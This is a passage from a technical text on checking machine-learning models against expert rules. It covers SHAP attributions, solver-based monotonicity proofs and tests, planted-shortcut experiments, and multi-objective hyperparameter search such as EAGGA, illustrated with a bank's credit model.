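The explanation of a single prediction was less useful. The unconstrained XGBoost model gave one site a 91% risk of spreading, although its groundwater lay at 5.65 m. SHAP attributed +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to acceleration, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater, in log-odds. An engineer would probably read this as a site near a free face with strong shaking and a steep slope, and accept the prediction. Groundwater, the input that makes the prediction a violation, ranks last. SHAP correctly showed the model's flaw, which is that groundwater had little influence on this prediction. But the explanation looks suspicious only to someone who already has the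 deep-water rule in mind, and that person could have caught the error from the depth and the prediction alone.

### How a solver proves a rule

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then statements, so a solver can treat a whole model as one long formula. It then searches for an input that breaks the rule. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees whose outputs add up to the log-odds of spreading:

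- If groundwater is shallower than 2.5 m, the first tree adds 0.3 or 0.5. Otherwise it adds −0.1 when acceleration is below 0.42 g and 0.05 when it is higher.
- The second tree adds 0.2 within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 farther away.

A counterexample to the deep-water rule needs groundwater below 5 m and log-odds above zero, which means a risk above 50%. Water that deep rules out the first tree's 0.3 and 0.5, so only four sums remain:

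| | Within 1 km | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration below 0.42 g | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Acceleration 0.42 g or more | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Two of the sums are positive, so the solver returns a counterexample, such as groundwater at 5.5 m, a distance of 0.5 km and an acceleration of 0.45 g. If the second tree added −0.1 near a free face instead of 0.2, the largest sum would be −0.05. The solver would then report that no counterexample exists, which would prove the rule for every site in the permitted range, including sites that were never measured.

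Kumar's full XGBoost model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. The solver discards whole groups of branches that contradict one another instead of listing every combination. It found each of the unconstrained model's four violations within a second. Proving the shaking rule for the constrained model took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in acceleration. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total. This is enough to prove the rule because if no tree's output falls as acceleration rises, their sum can't fall either. It can't disprove the rule, since a fall in one tree may be offset by a rise in another. The slowest query, on an EBM, took 22 minutes.

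For comparison, Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid with 200 values per input, or 1.6 billion sites. This took 184 seconds and found no violation of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. It lay between the grid points, in a strip of nearly flat ground 2.500 to 2.505 km from a free face. However, a strip five metres wide with a predicted risk of 54% may never matter to anyone. A bank that receives a counterexample should also check how many real applicants resemble it.

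Neural networks are harder, as Wurm's result implies, but small ones are manageable. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use the fact that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope in input $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i z_i\,a_i\,w_{ij},\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$, $a_i$ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and $z_i$ is 1 when the neuron is on. The solver looks for the lowest slope among all on-off patterns that some input can produce. If the lowest slope is not negative, the network is monotone. This took less than four seconds with 100 neurons, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical with around 1,000. For deeper networks they check two layers at a time, and they keep retraining with a stronger penalty until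 the network passes.

Liu and colleagues also found a case that would fool anyone who looks only at curves. In a network that predicts reoffending, one person's curves ran in the right direction for all four constrained inputs. But lowering several of those inputs together raised the predicted risk. The same could happen at the bank:

| | No late payments | One late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt ratio | 22% | 18% |
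| High debt ratio | 18% | 20% |

For an applicant with high debt and one late payment, both ICE curves rise from 18% to 20%. Yet the model predicts 22% for someone with low debt and no late payments. An ICE curve for that person would fall and reveal the fault, but the bank may have nobody like that in its sample.

### Testing without a proof

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may be able to request predictions but not see the trees. It can still invent pairs of applicants who differ only in the constrained inputs and look for a pair whose predictions are in the wrong order. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, compared three ways to choose the pairs. They trained 90 models, using nine learning algorithms on each of ten datasets, and allowed roughly 1,000 pairs per model.

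| How the method chooses pairs | Models with a violation found |
|---|---|
| Random generation with a standard testing tool | 42 |
| Random, but far from the pairs already chosen | 58 |
| Guided by a solver | 68 |

The guided method trains a decision tree to imitate the unknown model. A solver finds counterexamples in the tree, and the method tries them on the real model. If they are not counterexamples there too, the method adds the real model's outputs to the tree's training data and repeats the process. This was the fastest method on every model. It did badly on two hard-to-learn datasets, probably because the tree imitated the model poorly, and it missed nine models there that a random method caught.

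Together the three methods found violations in 77 models, so the standard random tool had passed at least 35 faulty ones. Two of the 77 came from LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, which Sharma and Wehrheim had set to keep the models monotone. Only the guided method found the violations in those two. A built-in constraint is a good reason to expect a pass, but the test is still worth running, because software can have bugs and the test takes little compute.

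### Which attributions can expose a violation

An attribution can serve as a test if every model that obeys the rule must produce attributions of a certain kind. An attribution of any other kind then proves a violation. Chen worked out which of these guarantees hold for Shapley values with a single reference and for integrated gradients:

| In a model that obeys the rule | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
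|---|---|---|
| An input's attribution never falls when only that input rises | Yes | No |
| A risk-raising input above its reference never gets a negative attribution | Yes | Yes |
| Of two inputs with equal values, the more serious gets at least as much | Yes, with a reference of zero | Yes, with a reference of zero |
| The more serious input always gets at least as much per unit | No | Yes |

The last row concerns rules like the one about 90-day and 60-day late payments. Chen shows how Shapley values can go wrong with the formula $f=\ln(1+10x_1+9x_2)$, where $x_1$ counts the more serious late payments and $x_2$ the milder ones. For someone with four serious late payments and one mild one, the Shapley values are about 2.7 in total for the serious ones, or 0.67 each, and 1.3 for the mild one, although the formula always gives the serious kind more weight. Integrated gradients give about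 0.80 for each serious payment and 0.72 for the mild one. The Shapley values mislead because each additional late payment adds less than the one before, which lowers the average for the four serious ones. Chen saw the same reversal in a network whose design enforced the rule.

The choice of reference can also cause a false alarm. In another of Chen's formulas, two inputs each equal 2, and both methods attribute 5 to the first and 4 to the second, which is the right order. Moving the first input's reference from 0 to 1 changes the attributions to 1.5 and 4, which reverses the order. The order is still reversed after dividing by each input's distance from its reference, which gives 1.5 and 2.

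None of these guarantees works in reverse, as Chen's applicant with the extra late payment showed.

### Planted faults

Deliberately training a model with a fault is another way to test how often explanations catch faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. Attribution maps from fifteen methods showed the shortcut. Their similarity to a map based on the background alone was 0.78 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0.

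The maps did not help to detect wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for the one with the shortcut and 1 or 2 for the one with wrong labels. The testers mostly judged the models by their predictions, even though they could also see the maps.

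In the bird experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), tested what happens when the user doesn't know. One task was to estimate age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They kept a model as "spurious" only if adding the tag to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the pre-puberty class, and as "normal" only if it changed no more than 10%.

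On tagged images, the spurious model's maps highlighted the tag, and their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But the normal model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag, so a user who suspects the tag could wrongly reject the normal model. On untagged images there is no tag to highlight, so a user who hasn't thought of tags gets no hint that the spurious model relies on them. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew about the blur.

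For untagged images, the spurious and normal models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but a user with only one model can't make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) followed up with a similar comparison of spurious and clean models, and concluded that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

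The 2022 experiment also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Without explanations, their median rating of the spurious model was 4 out of 5. With explanations it was 3, a more cautious rating but hardly a rejection. The median fell to 2 only for people who were warned about possible shortcuts and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

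Newer experiments rely less on people looking at maps one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises earlier work for lacking statistical tests over whole datasets. It ranks the regions of an image by importance and compares the rankings across models. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its automatic score detected 79% of planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on clean datasets.

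*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested models that read an image and a text together. For each prediction, its method computes how much came from the image, the text and their interaction, then measures how far this profile lies from its 25 nearest neighbours in a reference group. In a collection of chest X-rays with reports, for example, a planted hospital marker made the image the main influence instead of the text. After the researchers loosened the threshold for an unusual profile, the method detected 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms in 4.4% of normal cases on one dataset and 6.7% on the other.

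These results soften the 2022 conclusion, because the user no longer has to guess what the shortcut is. But a method that looks for unusual cases needs a reference group in which the shortcut is rare. If the bank's model relies on the branch code for every applicant, no applicant's profile will look unusual.

Software can also supply the expectations. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model that could query medical risk models but not inspect them. The researchers had reversed the effect of one input in each of eight combinations of model type and outcome. The language model found seven of the eight reversals in all three of its runs, including one that affected only 1% of patients. It never found the eighth, which changed predictions the least. A simpler, conventional audit script found all eight reversals.

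### Faults that nobody wrote a rule for

A solver checks only the rules it receives. The best argument for explanations is that they can draw attention to faults that nobody thought to write a rule against.

In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict a compound's spin Hall conductivity from its chemical formula. Spin Hall conductivity measures how well a material turns an electric current into a sideways flow of electron spin. They predicted it because calculating it from quantum mechanics takes about 1,000 processor hours per compound. The forest's average error was 114.5 units, slightly lower than that of two neural networks that also used the crystal structure, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem.

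One input, the share of a compound's outer electrons in p orbitals, had large positive SHAP values in compounds with platinum and smaller ones in other compounds of heavy elements. Platinum compounds dominate the top of the training data, so Mahshook and Banerjee suspected that the model was using this input partly as a sign of platinum. When they shuffled the input among platinum compounds to remove this association, the slope of its partial dependence curve fell from 3.7 to 0.53. A very different type of model showed the same pattern.

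If the suspicion was right, the model should underestimate good conductors that contain no platinum. Mahshook and Banerjee tested this with quantum-mechanical calculations for a few compounds:

| Compound | Contains platinum | Model's prediction | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPt₈ | Yes | 1,452 | 1,393 |
| BiPt | Yes | 814 | 1,229 |
| LiIr | No | 1,141 | 1,826 |
| HgOsPb₂ | No | 717 | 2,703 |

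The dramatic result for HgOsPb₂ is weaker evidence about platinum than it seems, because the model rarely predicts high values for any compound. It predicted no values above 2,000 among some 40,000 compounds, so it would probably have underestimated a compound at 2,703 with or without platinum. BiPt also counts against a clean division. Mahshook and Banerjee list it as a case of agreement, but they compare the prediction with 883, the highest value near the energy that matters in practice. By the measure they use for the other compounds, the model underestimated BiPt by a third.

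They also tried to correct the suspected bias by raising the scores of heavy-element compounds without platinum. The top 150 predictions then included 19 of the 25 test compounds with a conductivity of at least 1,000, up from 17. With a cut-off of 500, the correction mostly made the ranking worse. The bias may well be real, but its effect on the search for good conductors is small.

The same audit found an error in the training data. The dataset listed hafnium carbide at 3.62, the model predicted 695, and a new calculation gave 120, so the label was too low by a factor of about 30. The gap between the prediction and the label pointed to the error, and computing that gap does not require an explanation method.

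## Putting an explanation score into the search

An ordinary hyperparameter search ranks candidates by validation error alone. To tune for explanations as well, the bank needs to choose how to score each candidate's explanations and how to weigh that score against the error. Both choices affect which model the search selects, and neither has a standard answer.

### The tuning loop

The search repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

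1. Pick a combination of hyperparameters and train a model with it on the training set.
2. Measure the model's error on the validation set.
3. Explain the model's predictions for a sample of validation applicants, and turn the explanations into one number.
4. Record both numbers and use them to pick the next combination.

It then returns either one model or a Pareto front for the bank to choose from. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Karl and colleagues point out that even a random search, which ignores the scores in step 4, can return a front simply by keeping the non-dominated candidates from its records.

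Step 3 can add a lot of computation. Exact Shapley values take 32 predictions per person, so calculating them for 500 people for each of 625 combinations of hyperparameters takes 10 million predictions. Scores that the bank can read directly from the trees, such as the number of inputs in use, take almost no computation.

Like the error, the explanation score should come from validation data. The search in Popoola and Sheppard's *GESD* seems to break this rule, because it computed every candidate's scores on test data. It varied the learning rate, the length of training and the decision threshold, looking for neural networks whose explanations are equally stable for two groups of people, such as men and women. To measure stability, the method adds noise to a person's inputs, masks some of them, and measures the average change $\Delta$ in the attributions. The person's stability is $1/(1+\Delta)$,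 and the explanation score is the difference between the two groups' average stability.

The network chosen by the search did not beat a logistic regression on the explanation score, even though the regression had not been tuned for explanations. Both had a group difference of 0.01 on German Credit data, and the regression's difference was slightly smaller on the three other datasets. Choosing a simpler type of model may improve this score more than tuning a complicated one. The score also measures only the difference between groups, so two groups with equally unstable explanations get a perfect result.

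### What the search could score

| Explanation score | How the bank could compute it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural simplicity | Count the inputs, interactions and non-monotone effects in the model | People find models with fewer of these easier to understand |
| Attribution agreement | Rank the inputs with several methods and compare the rankings | Methods that agree are right about the model |
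| Stability | Change an applicant slightly, or repeat the calculation, and compare the explanations | The model's real reasons are similar for similar applicants |
| Match with expectations | Count how often predictions move against the bank's written list | The list is correct |
| Human ratings | Ask loan officers to rate explanations | Officers can recognise a good explanation |

Stability scores differ in whether they depend on the model. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines stability as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs of one method on one case, and uses ten runs. This measures the method's randomness, such as the sampling in KernelSHAP. An exact method would get a perfect score for every model, so the bank could not use this version to choose between models. Popoola and Sheppard's version changes the inputs, and its score depends on the model.

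For a bank that already has a list of expectations, the most obvious score is how well a model's explanations match them. But if the bank is certain that risk should rise with debt, it can impose that rule as a constraint instead of searching for a model that happens to obey it. The score is more useful for expectations that a constraint cannot express or that the bank holds only loosely, such as "branch code should hardly matter". Human ratings are too slow for a search with hundreds of candidates, unless people rate a few and software predicts the rest.

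The score can also be used during training. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trains a complicated model to be accurate and, at the same time, easy for a simple surrogate model to imitate. The surrogates imitated the model worst when the two goals were treated separately. Karl and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, which changes a model's parameters, from hyperparameter search.

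### Three ways to choose among the same candidates

Suppose the bank's search produces three candidates. The error is 1 minus AUC, and the explanation penalty ranges from 0 to 1, with lower values for better explanations.

| Candidate | Error | Explanation penalty | Equal-weight average | Equal-weight average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
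| C | 0.260 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.50 |

A weighted sum with equal weights picks C, the least accurate model, because the penalties range over 0.45 and the errors over only 0.06, so the penalty affects the ranking far more. If $w$ is the weight on error and $1-w$ the weight on the penalty, C wins when $w$ is below 0.75, B wins from 0.75 to about 0.97, and A wins above that. C therefore still wins when accuracy counts twice as much as explanations ($w = 2/3$).

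Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1, and note that papers on hyperparameter search seldom discuss the issue. The last column does this, with 0 for the best value among the three candidates and 1 for the worst, and B now wins. But this result depends on which candidates the search has tried. Adding a useless model that gives everybody the same prediction, with an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 0, would widen the range of errors to 0.3. The difference in error between B and C would then look small, and C would win again. Fixing the ranges before the search avoids this. One way to fix them is to use desirability functions, which convert each objective to a scale from 0 to 1 according to stated preferences.

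A weighted sum also can't select some non-dominated candidates, whatever the weights. If B had an error of 0.230 and a penalty of 0.30, it would look like a reasonable compromise, and neither A nor C would dominate it. But it would need $w$ below 0.87 to beat A and above 0.89 to beat C, so it could never win. The same is true of any candidate on an inward bend of the Pareto front. The Chebyshev method can find such candidates. It weights each candidate's shortfall from the best value on each objective, and picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Popoola and Sheppard chose their final networks this way, with a weight of 0.4 on AUC and 0.3 on each of their other two objectives.

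An accuracy tolerance avoids weights altogether. The bank decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose and takes the best explanation within that limit:

$$\text{minimise the penalty, subject to}\quad \text{error}\le \text{lowest error}+0.01 .$$

A and B qualify, and the rule picks B because it has the lower penalty. A bank can debate "one point of AUC" more easily than a weight of 0.9. The weakness is that the limit depends on the lowest error, which is partly due to luck because it is the minimum of several hundred noisy numbers. If one more candidate had an error of 0.198 and a penalty of 0.60, the limit would move to 0.208, B would no longer qualify, and the rule would pick A.

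The third approach returns the whole Pareto front, which here includes A, B and C. The bank can see that going from A to B raises the error by 0.010 and lowers the penalty by 0.30, while going from B to C raises the error by another 0.050 and lowers the penalty by only 0.15. Most people would probably choose B, but a person still has to make that choice.

### A tolerance chosen after the results

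Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, used a tolerance rule on image classifiers. They trained one network to classify images and map the regions that mattered, with KernelSHAP maps as training targets, and a second network only to classify. They call the difference between the two networks' parameters an "explainability vector". Adding this vector to another classifier's parameters lets that classifier produce such maps.

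How much of the vector to add is controlled by a multiplier, a hyperparameter that can be changed without retraining. The table shows averages over ten datasets. The rank correlation measures how closely a classifier's own maps agree with KernelSHAP's about which regions matter most.

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.4% | 0.120 |
| 0.7 | 91.1% | 0.204 |
| 0.8 | 90.9% | 0.213 |
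| 1.0 | 90.3% | 0.219 |
| 1.2 | 89.4% | 0.218 |

The rule chooses each dataset's multiplier using the results on the other nine. Among multipliers whose average accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best, it picks the one with the best rank correlation. It picked 0.7, the value used in the main experiments, for eight of the ten datasets, and a value between 0.6 and 0.8 for nine of the ten.

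Yoshikawa and colleagues say that this result is not strong support for a multiplier of 0.7. They first tried choosing the multiplier by explanation quality alone, which selected 1.0 or 1.1 for every dataset. After seeing that result, they chose both the tolerance rule and its value of 0.5 points, which they present as an illustration. With a tolerance of 1 point, the rule selects 0.9 for eight datasets.

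The choice makes little difference in their case, since maximising the rank correlation would have raised it by only 0.015 on average. It matters much more in the bank's example, where a tolerance of 0.005 selects A, 0.01 selects B and 0.06 selects C. Anyone who has already seen the three candidates can pick the tolerance that selects the one they want, so the bank should write the tolerance down before the search starts, as it did with its list of expectations.

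### Pareto fronts on new data

A model on the front for validation data may not be on the front for test data. Suppose the test errors of A and B are 0.214 and 0.209 and their penalties don't change. B then dominates A, and a bank that chose A for its accuracy has a model with both a higher error and a higher penalty than B.

To measure this, researchers need a single number for the quality of a whole front. The usual one is the hypervolume. The bank picks a reference point that is bad on both objectives, say an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, and computes the area of all points that are better than the reference but no better than some candidate on the front. For A, B and C this is

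$$0.01\times0.50+0.05\times0.80+0.24\times0.95=0.273 .$$

Each term is the area of a strip. Its width is the distance from the candidate's error to the next candidate's error, or to the reference for C, and its height is 1 minus the candidate's penalty. Without B, the total area would be 0.258. With more than two objectives, the area becomes a volume.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tuned random forests on the German Credit data for precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). They computed two hypervolumes on test data. The optimistic one assumes the user picks the models that hold up best, and the pessimistic one assumes the user picks the ones that hold up worst.

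| Trials | Validation | Test, pessimistic | Test, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

The extra 300 trials improved the front on validation data, but a user could by chance have ended up with a worse model than before. Neither objective was an explanation score, but a score computed from explanations of sampled applicants should have the same problem, because it changes with the sample. Structural scores, such as the number of inputs in a model, have the practical advantage that they don't change with the sample.

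### Three measures of structural simplicity

Researchers had already combined accuracy with the number of inputs, for example in a method that Moosbauer (2023), in *Towards explainable automated machine learning*, includes among the thesis's contributions. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, added interactions and monotonicity. For a model with $p$ inputs, they minimise the error together with three shares:

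$$NF=\frac{\text{inputs used}}{p},\qquad NI=\frac{\text{interacting pairs}}{p(p-1)/2},\qquad NNM=\frac{\text{non-monotone inputs}}{p}.$$

A model uses an input if changing that input alone changes the prediction for at least one case. Two inputs $j$ and $k$ interact unless the model splits into a part without $j$ plus a part without $k$:

$$f(x)=f_{-j}(x_{-j})+f_{-k}(x_{-k}).$$

An input is non-monotone if raising it increases the prediction in some cases and lowers it in others.

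Suppose the bank's model uses every input except branch code, lets debt ratio interact with credit score, and has monotone constraints on every input it uses except age. Then $NF=4/5$, $NI=1/10$ and $NNM=1/5$. If credit score also interacted with late payments, the method would count three interacting pairs instead of two. It treats interactions as transitive, so debt ratio and late payments would also count as a pair, since both interact with credit score. Long chains of interactions therefore raise $NI$ by more than their direct interactions alone would.

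For boosted trees, the method finds the first two shares by looking at every split in every tree. It takes the third from the constraints rather than the model's behaviour, because Schneider and colleagues considered tests of monotonicity too error-prone. An unconstrained input therefore counts as non-monotone even if its effect runs in one direction everywhere.

### Why interacting inputs share a constraint

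An ordinary search over tree depth and learning rate has little control over these shares. Schneider and colleagues therefore also search over the model's structure, meaning which inputs it uses, which of them may interact and which have a monotone constraint. The number of possible structures makes this difficult. If the bank chose freely for each input and each pair, with three options per constraint (rising, falling or none), its five inputs would allow 277,108 structures.

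The method reduces the number of structures by sorting inputs into groups. One group holds the inputs that the model leaves out. In each of the other groups, inputs may interact only with others in their group, and they are either all monotone or all unconstrained. This leaves 1,215 structures for the bank.

The argument for a shared setting is that an interaction can undo a constraint. In the earlier formula $f=x_1x_2$, the sign of $x_2$ determines the direction of $x_1$'s effect. If a learning algorithm constrains one input but lets it interact freely with an unconstrained one, the constraint may no longer guarantee the direction of the first input's effect. Constraining both is the simplest precaution that does not depend on the details of the algorithm.

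XGBoost does not need this precaution, because its constraint on debt ratio holds at every fixed value of the other inputs. For example, risk could rise with debt ratio at every age, but more steeply for the youngest and oldest applicants. XGBoost can fit this model, which is monotone in debt ratio but not in age. The grouped search cannot, because it would have to give both inputs the same setting. It has to constrain age, leave debt ratio unconstrained, or forbid the two from interacting.

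Debt ratio and credit score can share the setting "monotone" even though they affect risk in opposite directions. The method reverses the sign of any input for which the prediction should fall as the input rises, so every constraint becomes an increasing one. To find the direction, it fits a small decision tree to each input alone, computes Spearman's correlation between the input and the tree's predictions, and averages the correlation over ten repetitions.

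The direction therefore comes from the training data, whereas Koklev started from economic reasoning and used the data as a check. If risk falls as debt rises in the bank's records, the search may constrain the model to follow that pattern. This constraint improves $NNM$ as much as the correct one would. Schneider and colleagues say experts have to verify the resulting structure, and suggest that users with firm expectations could build them into the search.

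### The evolutionary search

The search algorithm is called EAGGA, short for "evolutionary algorithm" and "grouping genetic algorithm". It keeps a population of 100 candidates, each made up of ordinary hyperparameters and a group structure, and improves the population in rounds.

To create the first population, EAGGA estimates from the data which inputs are informative, which pairs interact strongly and which effects look monotone. It then draws random structures that favour these inputs, pairs and effects. In each round it selects parents by tournament, taking the better of two candidates, and produces ten offspring.

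Offspring mix the ordinary hyperparameters of two parents, with small random changes to some of the values. For the structures, EAGGA copies one or more groups from one parent into the other and deletes duplicates. Suppose it copies the group "late payments" from the first parent below into the second:

| | Left out | Groups | $NF$ | $NI$ | $NNM$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | Age, branch code | Late payments (monotone); debt ratio and credit score (monotone) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
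| Second parent | Branch code | Debt ratio, credit score and late payments (free); age (free) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Offspring | Branch code | Late payments (monotone); debt ratio and credit score (free); age (free) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A mutation can move an input to another group or change a group's constraint. The shares are calculated as if each model used everything its structure permits. After training an offspring, EAGGA checks which inputs and interactions the model used and updates the structure to match.

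EAGGA then selects 100 survivors from the ten offspring and the 100 parents and candidates from earlier rounds. It uses the selection method of NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm for several objectives. The method ranks the current Pareto front first, removes it, ranks the next front second, and so on. Within a front, it favours candidates far from their neighbours, so the survivors cover a wide range of trade-offs.

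Karl and colleagues warn that this ranking works very well for two objectives but breaks down with many, because hardly any candidate dominates another. EAGGA has four objectives, but it still did better overall than a random search over the same structures. On one dataset with 259 inputs, however, the evolution added nothing, and the gain came entirely from the initial estimates. A random search that started from the same first population reached a hypervolume of 0.919, against 0.918 for EAGGA. Without the informed start, EAGGA reached only 0.807.

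### The benchmark

Schneider and colleagues tested EAGGA with XGBoost on 20 yes-or-no prediction tasks with 4 to 970 inputs, and repeated each run 10 times. They compared it with XGBoost, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and elastic nets (linear models that can drop inputs), all tuned for AUC alone, and with an untuned random forest. Every method had 8 hours on one processor. The table shows how often a model from EAGGA's front dominated each competitor's best model on test data.

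| Competitor | Runs in which EAGGA dominated it |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% |
| EBM | 46% |
| XGBoost | 40% |
| Elastic net | 30% |

The competitors' models together never dominated EAGGA's whole front, and EAGGA had the larger average hypervolume on all 20 tasks.

These percentages mean different things because the scoring rules partly determine the result in advance. The competing XGBoost had no monotone constraints, so every input it used counted as non-monotone. It also tended to use nearly all inputs and interactions. Any EAGGA model with a smaller structure and an AUC at least as high therefore dominates it. The 40% is roughly the share of runs in which EAGGA lost no accuracy. In most of the other runs, the simpler models were less accurate, often only slightly.

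The elastic net is harder to dominate because it has no interactions and only monotone effects. EAGGA had to match it in both respects, use no more inputs and be at least as accurate. It did so in 30% of runs, which is arguably the most impressive of the four results.

The EBM was at a disadvantage. On some tasks, it ran with default settings because 8 hours was too short to tune it. The scoring also treated all its inputs as non-monotone, on the grounds that EBMs could not take monotone constraints. Kumar's constrained EBMs for earthquake damage show that they now can, so a new comparison could turn out differently.

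In a second comparison, ordinary XGBoost was tuned for the same four objectives, but the tuning could not choose the structure. EAGGA usually did better, and did worse only on tasks with few inputs. This comparison is fairer, although without access to constraints, XGBoost could lower $NNM$ only by using fewer inputs.

One of the tasks was to predict days with high ozone from 72 weather measurements. EAGGA returned 16 models, three of which appear here with the competitors:

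| Model | AUC | Inputs used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGGA, simplest | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EAGGA, five inputs | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | About 380 | 31 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | About 20 | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

Here EAGGA dominated only the random forest. The five-input model is still the most interesting result, because its AUC is only 0.037 below XGBoost's and a person could look at all its curves in a minute. A tolerance rule that accepts models within 0.03 of EAGGA's best AUC would include it, but with a tolerance of 0.01, every accepted model uses at least 31 inputs.

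The most accurate EAGGA model is simpler than XGBoost by every measure, but its 380 interacting pairs are still far too many for anyone to inspect. On a task with 308 inputs, EAGGA's most accurate models used 29% of them on average, or about 90, and reached an AUC of 0.860 against 0.864 for XGBoost. Even with that reduction, a model with 90 inputs may not be any easier to explain to a loan applicant than one with 308.

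The three shares are stand-ins for ease of explanation, and Schneider and colleagues did not test them on people. They acknowledge that a model with low values can still be complex. A monotone curve counts as simple whether it is a straight line or a staircase with 300 uneven steps. A model that uses only the branch code could score $NF=0.2$, $NI=0$ and $NNM=0$, the best possible result for a model that uses any input.

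### Limits instead of objectives

*Advancing Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, 2025), a later thesis that includes the EAGGA paper, cautions that approximating a whole Pareto front is not always the most efficient approach. The thesis also explores quality diversity optimisation, which looks for the best candidate in each of several categories, and uses it to find neural networks for devices with different hardware limits. A bank could use the same idea to find the best model with two inputs, the best with three and so on, without using computing time on models with 90.

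Two papers from 2026 set limits before the search. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, narrows the range of each hyperparameter to favour small models, then tunes for predictive performance alone, with at most 50 trials per setting. This needs no explanation score or rule for combining objectives, but the ranges reflect a judgement about simplicity that readers may overlook.

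*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) makes the limit explicit with a single number, $K$, that caps how many features a model may keep. The features can be original inputs, patterns mined from the data or ready-made interaction terms. By default the cap applies to each kind separately, so $K=10$ allows up to 30 features. A strict mode allows 10 in total. The method ranks original inputs by how informative each is about the outcome, so it may discard an input that matters only in combination with another, unless one of the patterns or interaction terms captures the combination.

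A hard limit is easy to state and audit, but a single run does not show how much AUC is lost by imposing it. If the bank allows five inputs, it cannot tell whether a sixth would have raised AUC by 0.001 or by 0.03 unless it runs the search again with a higher limit. A Pareto front shows this trade-off in one run. The extra computing is worthwhile mainly when the bank does not yet know what structure it wants. This bank has already made most of EAGGA's choices by hand, because it allows only five inputs and has a written list that fixes the directions and the permitted interactions.

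## Tuning for agreement and stability of attributions

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein tuned neural networks for accuracy and agreement between attribution methods at the same time. They assume that when several methods highlight the same inputs, the model has probably learned meaningful patterns instead of spurious correlations. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, also recommends using agreement to choose models, but its reason is that high agreement suggests the highlighted inputs influence the model and are not artifacts of one explanation method.

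The argument in *EXCODER* is about the fidelity of the explanations, while Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein draw a conclusion about the quality of the model. That conclusion is risky because two methods also agree when both detect that the model relies on a shortcut, as they did for the bank's branch-code model.

### Three measures of agreement

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein first average each method's attributions over all cases. Write $E[i,j]$ for the average that method $i$ gives to input $j$, with $n$ methods and $m$ inputs. Their three measures are the sum of the largest differences, the sum of the variances and the mean rank correlation:

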